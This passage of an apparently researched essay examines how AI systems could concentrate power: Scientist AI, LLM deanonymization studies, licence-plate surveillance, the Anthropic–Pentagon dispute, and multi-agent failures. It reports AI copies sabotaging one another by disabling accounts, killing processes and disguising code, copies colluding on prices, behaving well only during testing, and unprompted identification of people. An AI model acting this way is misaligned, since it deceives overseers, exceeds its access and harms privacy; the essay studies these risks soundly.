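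Grace thinks each of these changes would be a big deal alone but probably wouldn't threaten humanity with extinction. A large supply of cheap thinking even "seems actively great" on its own. A more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. The danger comes from the combination, in which new agents whose values don't favour human flourishing end up controlling most of the new thinking.

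The three capacities belong to the flood of cheap thinking, so Grace's distinction supports the view that they aren't the whole problem. It doesn't support the stronger claim that only goals matter. A few agents with strange values and little computing power would be a nuisance, and they would threaten everyone only if they also had abundant cheap thinking. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar conclusion about machines that act on their own. They list capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards among the conditions for catastrophe, and warn that evidence for one condition isn't evidence for the others.

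People who agree that goals matter may still disagree about how likely bad ones are. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course was already fixed, and further measurements could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most bad judgement. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it ignored the traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with something important. This wouldn't catch a system that behaved well only during testing, a kind of deception they regard as an important but manageable engineering problem.

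### A machine that knows a great deal and wants nothing

One way to test whether the danger depends on goals is to imagine a machine that takes in as much information as the three capacities allow but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building something like this, which they call Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the researchers whose work made today's AI possible.

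Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use the theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If a customer's boiler stopped working, the system might put the chance of a broken pump at 60% and of a blocked valve at 30%. It would not book the repair or have the goal of getting the boiler fixed. Unlike an AI agent, which learns to achieve things in the world, Scientist AI would learn only to estimate how likely statements are to be true.

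Predictions can influence events. If a trusted machine announced that a candidate would lose, some supporters might stay home and make the prediction come true. A system that learned to exploit this effect would have acquired something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have Scientist AI answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on events. They would also fix its training objective in advance, independently of what happens in the real world. The objective has a single best solution, so they expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer. They cite evidence that current AI systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception with more computing power.

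They suggest that scientists could use such a system to find explanations and choose experiments. It could also estimate the chance that an ordinary AI agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. It might eventually help researchers build even more capable AI safely.

If this plan works, it gives the argument from goals considerable support. Bengio and colleagues list running many instances in parallel among the advantages that could make AI agents superhuman and dangerous. Scientist AI could also run many instances and take in as much input as any agent, but it would never try to escape, gain resources or prevent someone from switching it off. The plan may not work. Its designers include several protections against goals that emerge by accident, which suggests they are not sure that none could.

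### A goal supplied by someone else

A system without goals can still help people pursue theirs. The police in the invented city could give Scientist AI a recording of everyone's conversations and ask how likely each resident is to join a protest. The system would give them a million accurate probabilities, which they could use for their own purposes.

Someone could even turn the system back into an agent. A program of perhaps a few pages could generate a hundred plans for winning an election by fraud, ask the system how likely each is to succeed, carry out the best one and start again with the results. The program would contain the goal, but the intelligence would come from the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues show that predictions can be used to choose experiments, and they could be used to choose crimes in much the same way. Their proposed safeguards would let the system withhold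 answers that break ethical guidelines, but this helps only if the operator leaves the safeguards switched on.

Even a well-meaning operator will find it difficult to withhold answers, because harmless questions can serve a harmful purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone asking a model to write a persuasive email. Whether the email is for marketing or fraud depends on what the person does with it, and the model has no information about that. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that people can do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy.

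A defender of the argument could answer that goals still determine the danger, and that the goals in these cases are human ones. That is true, but reach matters even so. In the earlier example of falling surveillance costs, the police came to watch nearly everyone even though their aims had not changed.

Scientist AI could replace the people who listen in on others, but it would leave one human safeguard in place because it couldn't arrest anyone. The police would have the names of everyone likely to protest, but would still need officers willing to arrest them. An AI agent controlling robots could replace those officers too. Taking away a machine's goals therefore protects people much better against coups than against surveillance.

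### Observations that would separate the two arguments

The two arguments predict different results when an organisation changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | If organisations are a good guide | If aims and judgement decide |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred times as many instances, with the same aims | Harm grows roughly as it would in a larger organisation | Harm stays low if the aims and judgement are good |
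| Different aims, with the same number of instances | Outside controls such as audits and courts contain most of the difference | Harm changes a great deal |
| AI instances replace the staff, with the same managers and powers | Little changes | The result depends on what the instances refuse to do |

Replacing human staff with AI may be the easiest change to study. Researchers could set up a simulated benefits office and send human volunteers and AI instances the same series of orders, most of them routine but a few clearly illegal. If outside auditors stopped the illegal orders equally often in both versions, that would support the comparison with organisations. If one AI model obeyed all the illegal orders and another refused them all, and the auditors caught few of them, that would suggest that a model's training matters more than the rules around it.

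Suppose the cost of monitoring falls and officials then watch far more people, with the same aims and no new staff, using a well-tested system that does exactly what they ask. This would count against both arguments, because neither bad goals in the machine nor the ordinary growth of an organisation could explain the increase.

Evidence from real organisations will be harder to interpret than the results of an experiment, because organisations will probably give the most reach to the systems they trust most. The machines that operate in the most places may therefore also be the ones with the best aims and judgement. Their record could make great reach look harmless even if it would be disastrous in a system with worse aims or judgement.

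## Whether reading everything gives power over people

Reading gives power over people only if the reader can connect the text to a person, draw correct conclusions from it and then act on them. A blackmailer who finds an anonymous confession online, for example, can't do much with it until they know who wrote it. The same is true of an official who finds an anonymous complaint about the government, or a stalker whose victim has moved away and posts under another name. AI systems have become good at connecting text to people, but their conclusions are often wrong, and people are usually still needed to act on them.

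### Naming anonymous writers

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents with access to web search could work out who wrote a set of posts. Because nobody can check an answer about someone who is truly anonymous, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each person's posts revealed. The agent searched the web, weighed what it found and either named someone or gave up.

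It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about the rest. Two measures describe this result. Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are right, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds:

precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) = 90%

recall = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for a federal agent, three hours would cost $150.

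In a separate test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They compared a system built from language models, which can work from ordinary prose, with an older method that compares fixed lists of facts such as employers, cities and programming languages. The older method was adapted from a study that unmasked Netflix customers by their film ratings. With a threshold strict enough for 99% of guesses to be right, the older method found 0.1% of the matches and the language model system found 45.1%. The system's search for similar profiles found only 4.4% on its own, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates.

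These people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile isn't hiding and probably mentions their job and city more freely than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their other results show that matching is harder when people disclose less. When they split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

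Later work also shows that success depends heavily on the person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 anonymised interviews Anthropic had released about how people use AI at work. They confirmed matches for 43, or 3.4%, though nobody outside the company can be sure who the interviewees were. They also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and the best models identified 47% to 48% of those. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker could link at least one chatbot conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of people who used AI for coding, but for only about 10% of ordinary users, even when the attacker tolerated a 10% rate of false matches.

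### Lower cost or superhuman skill

Lermen and colleagues attribute their results more to lower cost than to superhuman skill. The agents used clues that a good investigator would also notice, such as a hobby, a former employer or a conference someone had attended. In a blog post about the study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen suggests a test for pseudonymous writers: if a team of smart investigators could identify you from your posts, an AI agent probably can too.

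Nine months later, that explanation looked incomplete. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a single piece of writing without web search or a list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

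People could still understand the individual clues. In one case, the model cited a reviewer's description of their own field, their unusual position in a specialist debate and their British spelling. A colleague might recognise a friend from such clues, but the conference reviews came from 3,342 people, and no human reader knows the habits and opinions of that many writers.

Recognising people by their writing is probably the best current example of what a machine gains by reading almost everything. The model's weights retain something of each prolific writer in the training data, so every copy of the model can recognise the same writers. The ability disappears when the model hasn't seen enough of someone's writing. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by people it rated as unknown.

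| Whose text | What the AI had | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users with over 500 recent posts in the same forum | One comment | 69% |
| Hacker News users with public LinkedIn profiles | Summary of posts, web search | 67% |
| Conference reviewers | One review | 55% |
| People interviewed about AI at work | Interview, web search | 3.4% |
| Reddit users with no recent posts in the same forum | One comment | 2% |

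For people who have written a lot in public, these results meet the second test for a new kind of risk. The effort an investigation took used to protect them, but one now costs a few dollars. Defences help only a little. When Desai and colleagues had an AI system rewrite Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10%. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. An agent may even identify someone by accident. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked.

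People who write little are still mostly safe from this, but they also drive cars.

### What American police already do

Number-plate readers photograph every vehicle that passes. Engineers in Britain developed them in the 1970s to help with terrorism investigations. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, says it has over 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) compares that figure with counts of about 110,000 by volunteer mappers and 175,000 by a private researcher.

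AI makes the pictures easier to search. An officer with no plate number can type a description, such as a green saloon with a flag sticker, and the system finds matching cars. As Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* points out, somebody used to have to search the footage by hand. Many police departments also share their records, so an officer in Texas can search for a car in Massachusetts.

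US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no contract with Flock, but it can ask local police to search on its behalf. Democracy Now!'s *A Company That Trades Privacy for Profit* reports that journalists found over 4,000 searches that may have been for ICE, and that police in Dayton, Ohio, audited searches of their cameras and found more than 7,000 for immigration enforcement. Flock asks officers to give a reason for each search. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras, has seen reasons such as "hehehe" and "LOL".

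Other searches had nothing to do with immigration. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* describes police looking for people connected to protests and known activist groups. In 2025 authorities searched 83,000 cameras for a woman they suspected of having an abortion, according to the Dallas Observer's *Opposition mounts to police camera 'surveillance state' in Dallas-Fort Worth*. Officers have also used the system for personal reasons. The Week's *Tools of surveillance* describes a police chief in Georgia who looked up a girlfriend and her teenage daughter 600 times. In Wisconsin, a sheriff's deputy didn't leave her house for a week after learning that a former partner, also an officer, had been searching for her car over a dozen times a day.

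The cameras also help the police catch dangerous people. Officials in Providence, Rhode Island, credited them with helping to find a gunman who had killed two people at Brown University in 2025. Flock estimates that police used its cameras in more than a million investigations that year, though officers might have solved many of those cases without them.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that a state that wants to enforce immigration law will do so whatever Flock does. He is right that the state would still try, but Flock lets it do so on a larger scale because searching the whole network takes almost no effort.

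All this is well documented, and it gives officers power over people in the ordinary sense. They can find someone who doesn't want to be found, then arrest or harass that person. But a person still chose each target, and officers still had to make the arrest. The cameras also depend on public consent, and more than 50 towns and cities have cancelled their contracts in recent years. In August 2026 Flock cut how long it normally keeps records from 30 days to seven, and from January police customers must use a tool that flags unusual searches, according to FOX 9's *How many Flock cameras are in Minnesota?*.

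### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Many people fear that a government will use AI to combine everything it can obtain about everyone, which is much broader than searching for one car. There is less public evidence about this, partly because intelligence agencies work in secret. But Anthropic disclosed during a dispute with the US Department of Defense that its AI, Claude, had been widely used for intelligence analysis.

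The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Amodei (2026) explained the surveillance exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. US agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but Amodei argued that powerful AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was already illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

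Amodei and Parnell may have meant different things by "surveillance". If the term covers only what the law forbids, a promise to obey the law rules it out. If it includes combining records that the government has bought legally, a contract for all lawful purposes would allow it.

In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which let it stop its contractors from using Claude. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

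The dispute bears on whether a machine's refusals can protect people when a government no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but it is not evidence that the military uses AI to watch Americans. The appeals court majority in Washington accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that a supplier who openly enforced its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address. If the majority's view stands, a government that dislikes a model's refusals can drop the supplier and push its contractors to do the same.

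### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a government does combine everything, and asks an AI system to find people who are planning an attack. The country has 10 million inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are plotters. The system catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else:

true alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

precision: 990 ÷ (990 + 99,990) = about 1%

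A system that is 99% accurate is wrong about 99% of the people it flags, because innocent people outnumber plotters by nearly 10,000 to one. If each alarm takes an investigator one day to check, the government needs about 400 investigators for a year. Investigators may also stop taking the alarms seriously after the first few hundred false alarms.

The system is more useful if it wrongly flags fewer innocent people, but reading more about the same people doesn't necessarily achieve that. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent people, it raises about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 990 true ones. About half the alarms are then true, and eight investigators can check them all in a year.

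A government could try to reduce false alarms by running a second check on everyone the system flagged. If that check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 99% of the true ones. But a second copy of the same model, given the same messages, will probably misread the same joke. An independent check needs different evidence, which a person often has to collect.

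This problem arises every day with number-plate readers. According to the ACLU, fewer than 1% of the cars they scan have any link to a crime, so a random misreading will nearly always involve an innocent driver. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera misread a 7 as a 2 and matched Brandon Upchurch's car to a stolen one. Police stopped him at gunpoint, a police dog attacked him, and he spent hours in jail. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, has confirmed at least 24 cases in which plate-reader errors led police to stop, detain or jail a motorist.

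Human review doesn't always stop a mistake. In October 2025 an AI system that looks for guns on security cameras raised an alarm about a 16-year-old who had an empty Doritos bag outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system's security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't realise this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the boy before they found the bag. Almost nothing that pupils carry is a gun, so even a very good detector will produce false alarms like this if enough schools use it.

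The same arithmetic limits attempts to name anonymous writers, because most people a government searches for may not be in its records. A system can make fewer false matches by guessing only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 has one. That seems optimistic, because the system could then wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such people. If it wrongly named one in 5,000 of them, about 4% of its answers would be right.

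### How much data can predict about a life

Knowing who someone is and where they drove yesterday is different from knowing what they will do next year. The best-known test of prediction from large amounts of personal data dates from 2020. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues) used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. 160 research teams received almost 13,000 pieces of information per family, covering birth to age nine, and predicted outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home.

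The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple formula that used four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best entries.

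More data and newer methods have since improved predictions on some questions. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on records of health, work and income for the population of Denmark. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and it was right about 78% of the time in a test group where half of them had died. Far fewer die in the general population. If 2% die, and the model is right about 78% of both those who die and those who survive, only about 7% of the people it predicts will die actually do. Its predictions could be useful to an insurer who sets prices for thousands of people, but they give little information about any one of them.

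For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families to find out what the predictions had missed. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some important events happen after the data is collected, and others are never recorded.

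None of these studies gave a model years of someone's private conversations, which might reveal plans that surveys and tax records don't contain. A machine that read someone's message about a protest on Saturday could guess where they would be from that message alone. So the limit applies more to distant outcomes than to the next few days, which are often what the police care about.

### Whether intimidation needs accuracy

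A government that wants to catch plotters needs alarms that are mostly true. One that wants to frighten people needs much less. Suppose the system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else looks for critics instead, and that the government punishes everyone it flags. What matters to a person who is deciding whether to speak is how much speaking adds to the risk:

reason to stay quiet = (risk if you speak − risk if you don't) × severity of the punishment

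When a system is 99% accurate for both critics and other people, speaking raises a person's risk of punishment from 1% to 99%. If critics are rare enough, nearly everyone the government punishes is someone who never criticized it, but each critic still has a strong reason to keep quiet. Even a system that catches 60% of critics and wrongly flags 10% of other people makes speaking six times as dangerous as silence. The system needs some accuracy, because staying quiet would protect nobody if the government punished people at random.

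In practice people rarely know how accurate a system is, so they respond to what they believe about it. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Monthly views had risen to about 3 million, and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and few of these readers can have known whether the agency would notice them or draw the right conclusion. But the study covers one event, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

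The same idea gets some support from an experiment in *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016), which showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. Among those who accepted such monitoring as necessary, the reminder made people less willing to comment when they thought most others disagreed with them. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and the effect was not the same for everyone. Neither study compared an accurate system with an inaccurate one, so the claim that an inaccurate system can intimidate people rests partly on the reasoning above.

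Intimidation also hurts the government, because people who are afraid stop writing what they think, and the government then learns less about them from a machine that reads everything. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they say. AI may ease the dilemma where it records what people do instead of what they say, since it is easier to praise the government in a message than to avoid every camera on the way to a meeting.

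## Whether many copies act as one agent, and fail as one

A system that listened to everyone in the invented city would consist of thousands of instances. These copies might coordinate, each doing a different part of a job so that the parts fit, or they might all make the same mistakes. The most alarming descriptions of such a system conflate these two possibilities by treating the copies as one watcher with one purpose. So far, copies have shared mistakes much more reliably than they have coordinated. Coordinating requires them to exchange messages, but they can share a blind spot without ever communicating.

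### Jobs that a team does better, and worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They organised the teams in four ways. In the simplest, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers together. In the others, the agents reported to a lead agent, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, organisation and task. They gave each team roughly the same total number of steps as the single agent, so a team could do better only by using its steps better.

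| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can go through company filings while another looks for news. The planning task of building a stone wall in Minecraft is not. A single agent did it by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks in place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

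The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it understates what a company with enough chips could do, since that company could give each of a hundred agents a full budget. The extra computing would help with the financial analysis but not much with the wall, where each step has to wait for the one before. The models date from 2025, and the researchers' formula for predicting scores explains little more than a third of the variation, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between tasks.

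Larger teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications together, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Eight is clearly not a general limit, since 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but in that case OpenAI's staff carried ideas between groups.

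Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether copies can combine facts that different instances hold, as the hundred telephone calls require. Groups of four copies had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other Claude models between 17% and 36%, which is worse than chance. Human committees are prone to the same failure. They discuss what everyone already knows, and the person with the decisive fact either never mentions it or gives way.

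### Safety as nobody's part of the job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked at what happens to safety when agents divide a job. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them:

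(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice. They gave the job either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models.

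The manager split the program into eight modules and each coder worked on one. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it sent sick people home. Agents that did discover this often treated the problem as outside their own module. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who don't help because others are present.

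These results count against Sotala's expectation that copies with shared goals and no self-interest would avoid the problems of human organisations. The coders had nothing to gain by shirking, and each did the part that the manager had assigned, but no one was assigned to check the whole.

The size of the problem is hard to predict. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, all of them Claude models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The results for remedies were more consistent. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but most teams came close to matching the single agent when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file.

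Those teams had one client, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave every agent a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each had an agent to submit jobs. Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of what the best possible plan would have, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

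Some failures were due only to timing. When several users shared a food order or a booking, one user's special request was almost always sent to the agent that completed it, but that agent had the request in context in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the rest, the agent completed the order or booking before reading its messages. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed.

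Failures that a rule can fix so easily are probably not permanent. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent had reached without them. But agents that belong to different companies and meet in the same booking system have no common manager to give them such instructions.

### Distance and broken links

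Instructions can't shorten the distance between two copies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away:

20,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1 seconds

Real cables take detours, so the delay is usually longer. Even in a vacuum, light would need 67 milliseconds.

The delay in sending messages across the world would barely affect agents that only exchange messages. The Navier–Stokes agents each produced about 41 tokens per second on average, so an agent could write four more tokens while its message was in transit. The delay matters much more if the copies are to think as one. If two copies on opposite sides of the Earth had to agree on each token before either wrote the next, every token would need a message and a reply. That exchange takes at least 0.2 seconds, so the pair could write at most five tokens per second.

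A broken link between instances causes worse trouble than a slow one. Suppose a company has $1,000 left for repairs, and two instances, in Paris and Sydney, can both approve them. The link between them fails, and each receives a request for $800. If both approve, the company overspends by $600, and if both wait, neither customer gets a repair, although there was money for one. Computer scientists describe this as a choice between consistency, where every part of a system works from the same up-to-date records, and availability, where every part keeps answering requests. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no distributed system can guarantee both while its links are down, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later.

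The proof still applies to instances with identical weights, because the Paris instance doesn't know what has happened in Sydney. The company could decide in advance that each instance may spend up to $500 on its own, but then neither could approve an $800 repair alone. A machine in many places can act as one agent on matters that it has settled beforehand or has time to discuss, but each copy has to respond to anything sudden by itself.

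### One agent or many

Philosophers disagree about whether the Paris and Sydney instances are one agent or two. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six things people have taken an AI "self" to be: the weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model plus the system around it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says he thinks users talk to something smaller than the model, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. On this view, the hundred telephone calls involve a hundred entities. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes a related point with the film *Her*, in which the AI Samantha knows how many people she is talking to at once. An instance of a current model, however, has no access to the memories of other instances. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*,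 the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects even the idea that a conversation is enough to make a lasting partner, and links it to Derek Parfit's theories of personal identity.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a rival view, that all the instances of a model that show the same character belong to one mind because the character resides in the weights they share. The main objection is that nothing psychological connects the instances. One may believe that a customer's boiler is working while another believes that it isn't, and neither will learn that they disagree.

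Safety depends mostly on whether the copies have the same goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a formal example of two agents that each choose whatever best serves a shared goal. A model with a single agent making both choices describes them equally well, so for prediction they can be treated as one agent, even if their memories are separate.

Identical weights don't guarantee a shared goal, though. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended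 by force or didn't end. Copies also cooperated when their instructions made them rivals. In a pricing game, copies acting as sellers were each told to maximise their own profit, but they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

In both experiments the copies got their goals from an operator, who can give different copies different goals. Neither experiment tested the kind of goal people fear in a misaligned system, which comes from training and persists whatever the operator says. Every copy would share such a goal, and that might have given the rival programmers a reason to stop fighting.

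Courts will need to decide whether many copies count as one agent sooner than philosophers will. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a penalty must fall on the right AI agent to deter it. Deleting the instance that broke the law would do little to deter copies that share its goals and keep running. They propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run. The company would hold the money and computing power that its agents need, so the agents in charge would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. If this worked, courts could fine the company without counting instances, and the whole group would bear the loss. The proposal depends on the agents having goals stable enough for a fine to frustrate.

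### The same mistake many times

Copies of a model sometimes make the same choice without coordinating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on a shared project, 18 of them gave their part the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models did far better than people in games that reward choosing the same option, and far worse in games that reward choosing different ones. This tendency helps two copies that have lost contact and need to meet, but it is a problem when they need to cover different doors.

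Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both got it wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. They agreed 60% of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies. The same pattern appeared among 349 models on another set of questions.

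Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also tend to pick them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. The 60% agreement shows that a second model is a weaker check than it looks, whatever the cause, but not that nearly half of that agreement comes from a defect peculiar to AI.

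For copies of a single model, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, worked out how little a crowd can add. They had copies of a small model bet on the answers to questions, and measured the correlation between their errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the copies always err together. The number of independent forecasters that *N* copies are worth is:

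*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between copies was about 0.70, so ten copies were worth 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, 10,000 copies would be worth 1.43. The researchers tested up to 40 copies and found no gain in accuracy over one. Combining two different models raised the figure for ten agents to about 2.3. Training models to give answers people prefer seems to be part of the cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the copies look more alike than they would on other subjects.

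### When every employer uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision makers who would otherwise judge separately. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can leave everyone worse off even if the algorithm is better than what each of them used before. For example, two firms might hire one after the other from the same applicants. If they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes. If the second firm used its own ranking, even a slightly worse one, it might find a good applicant whom the first firm's ranking had missed.

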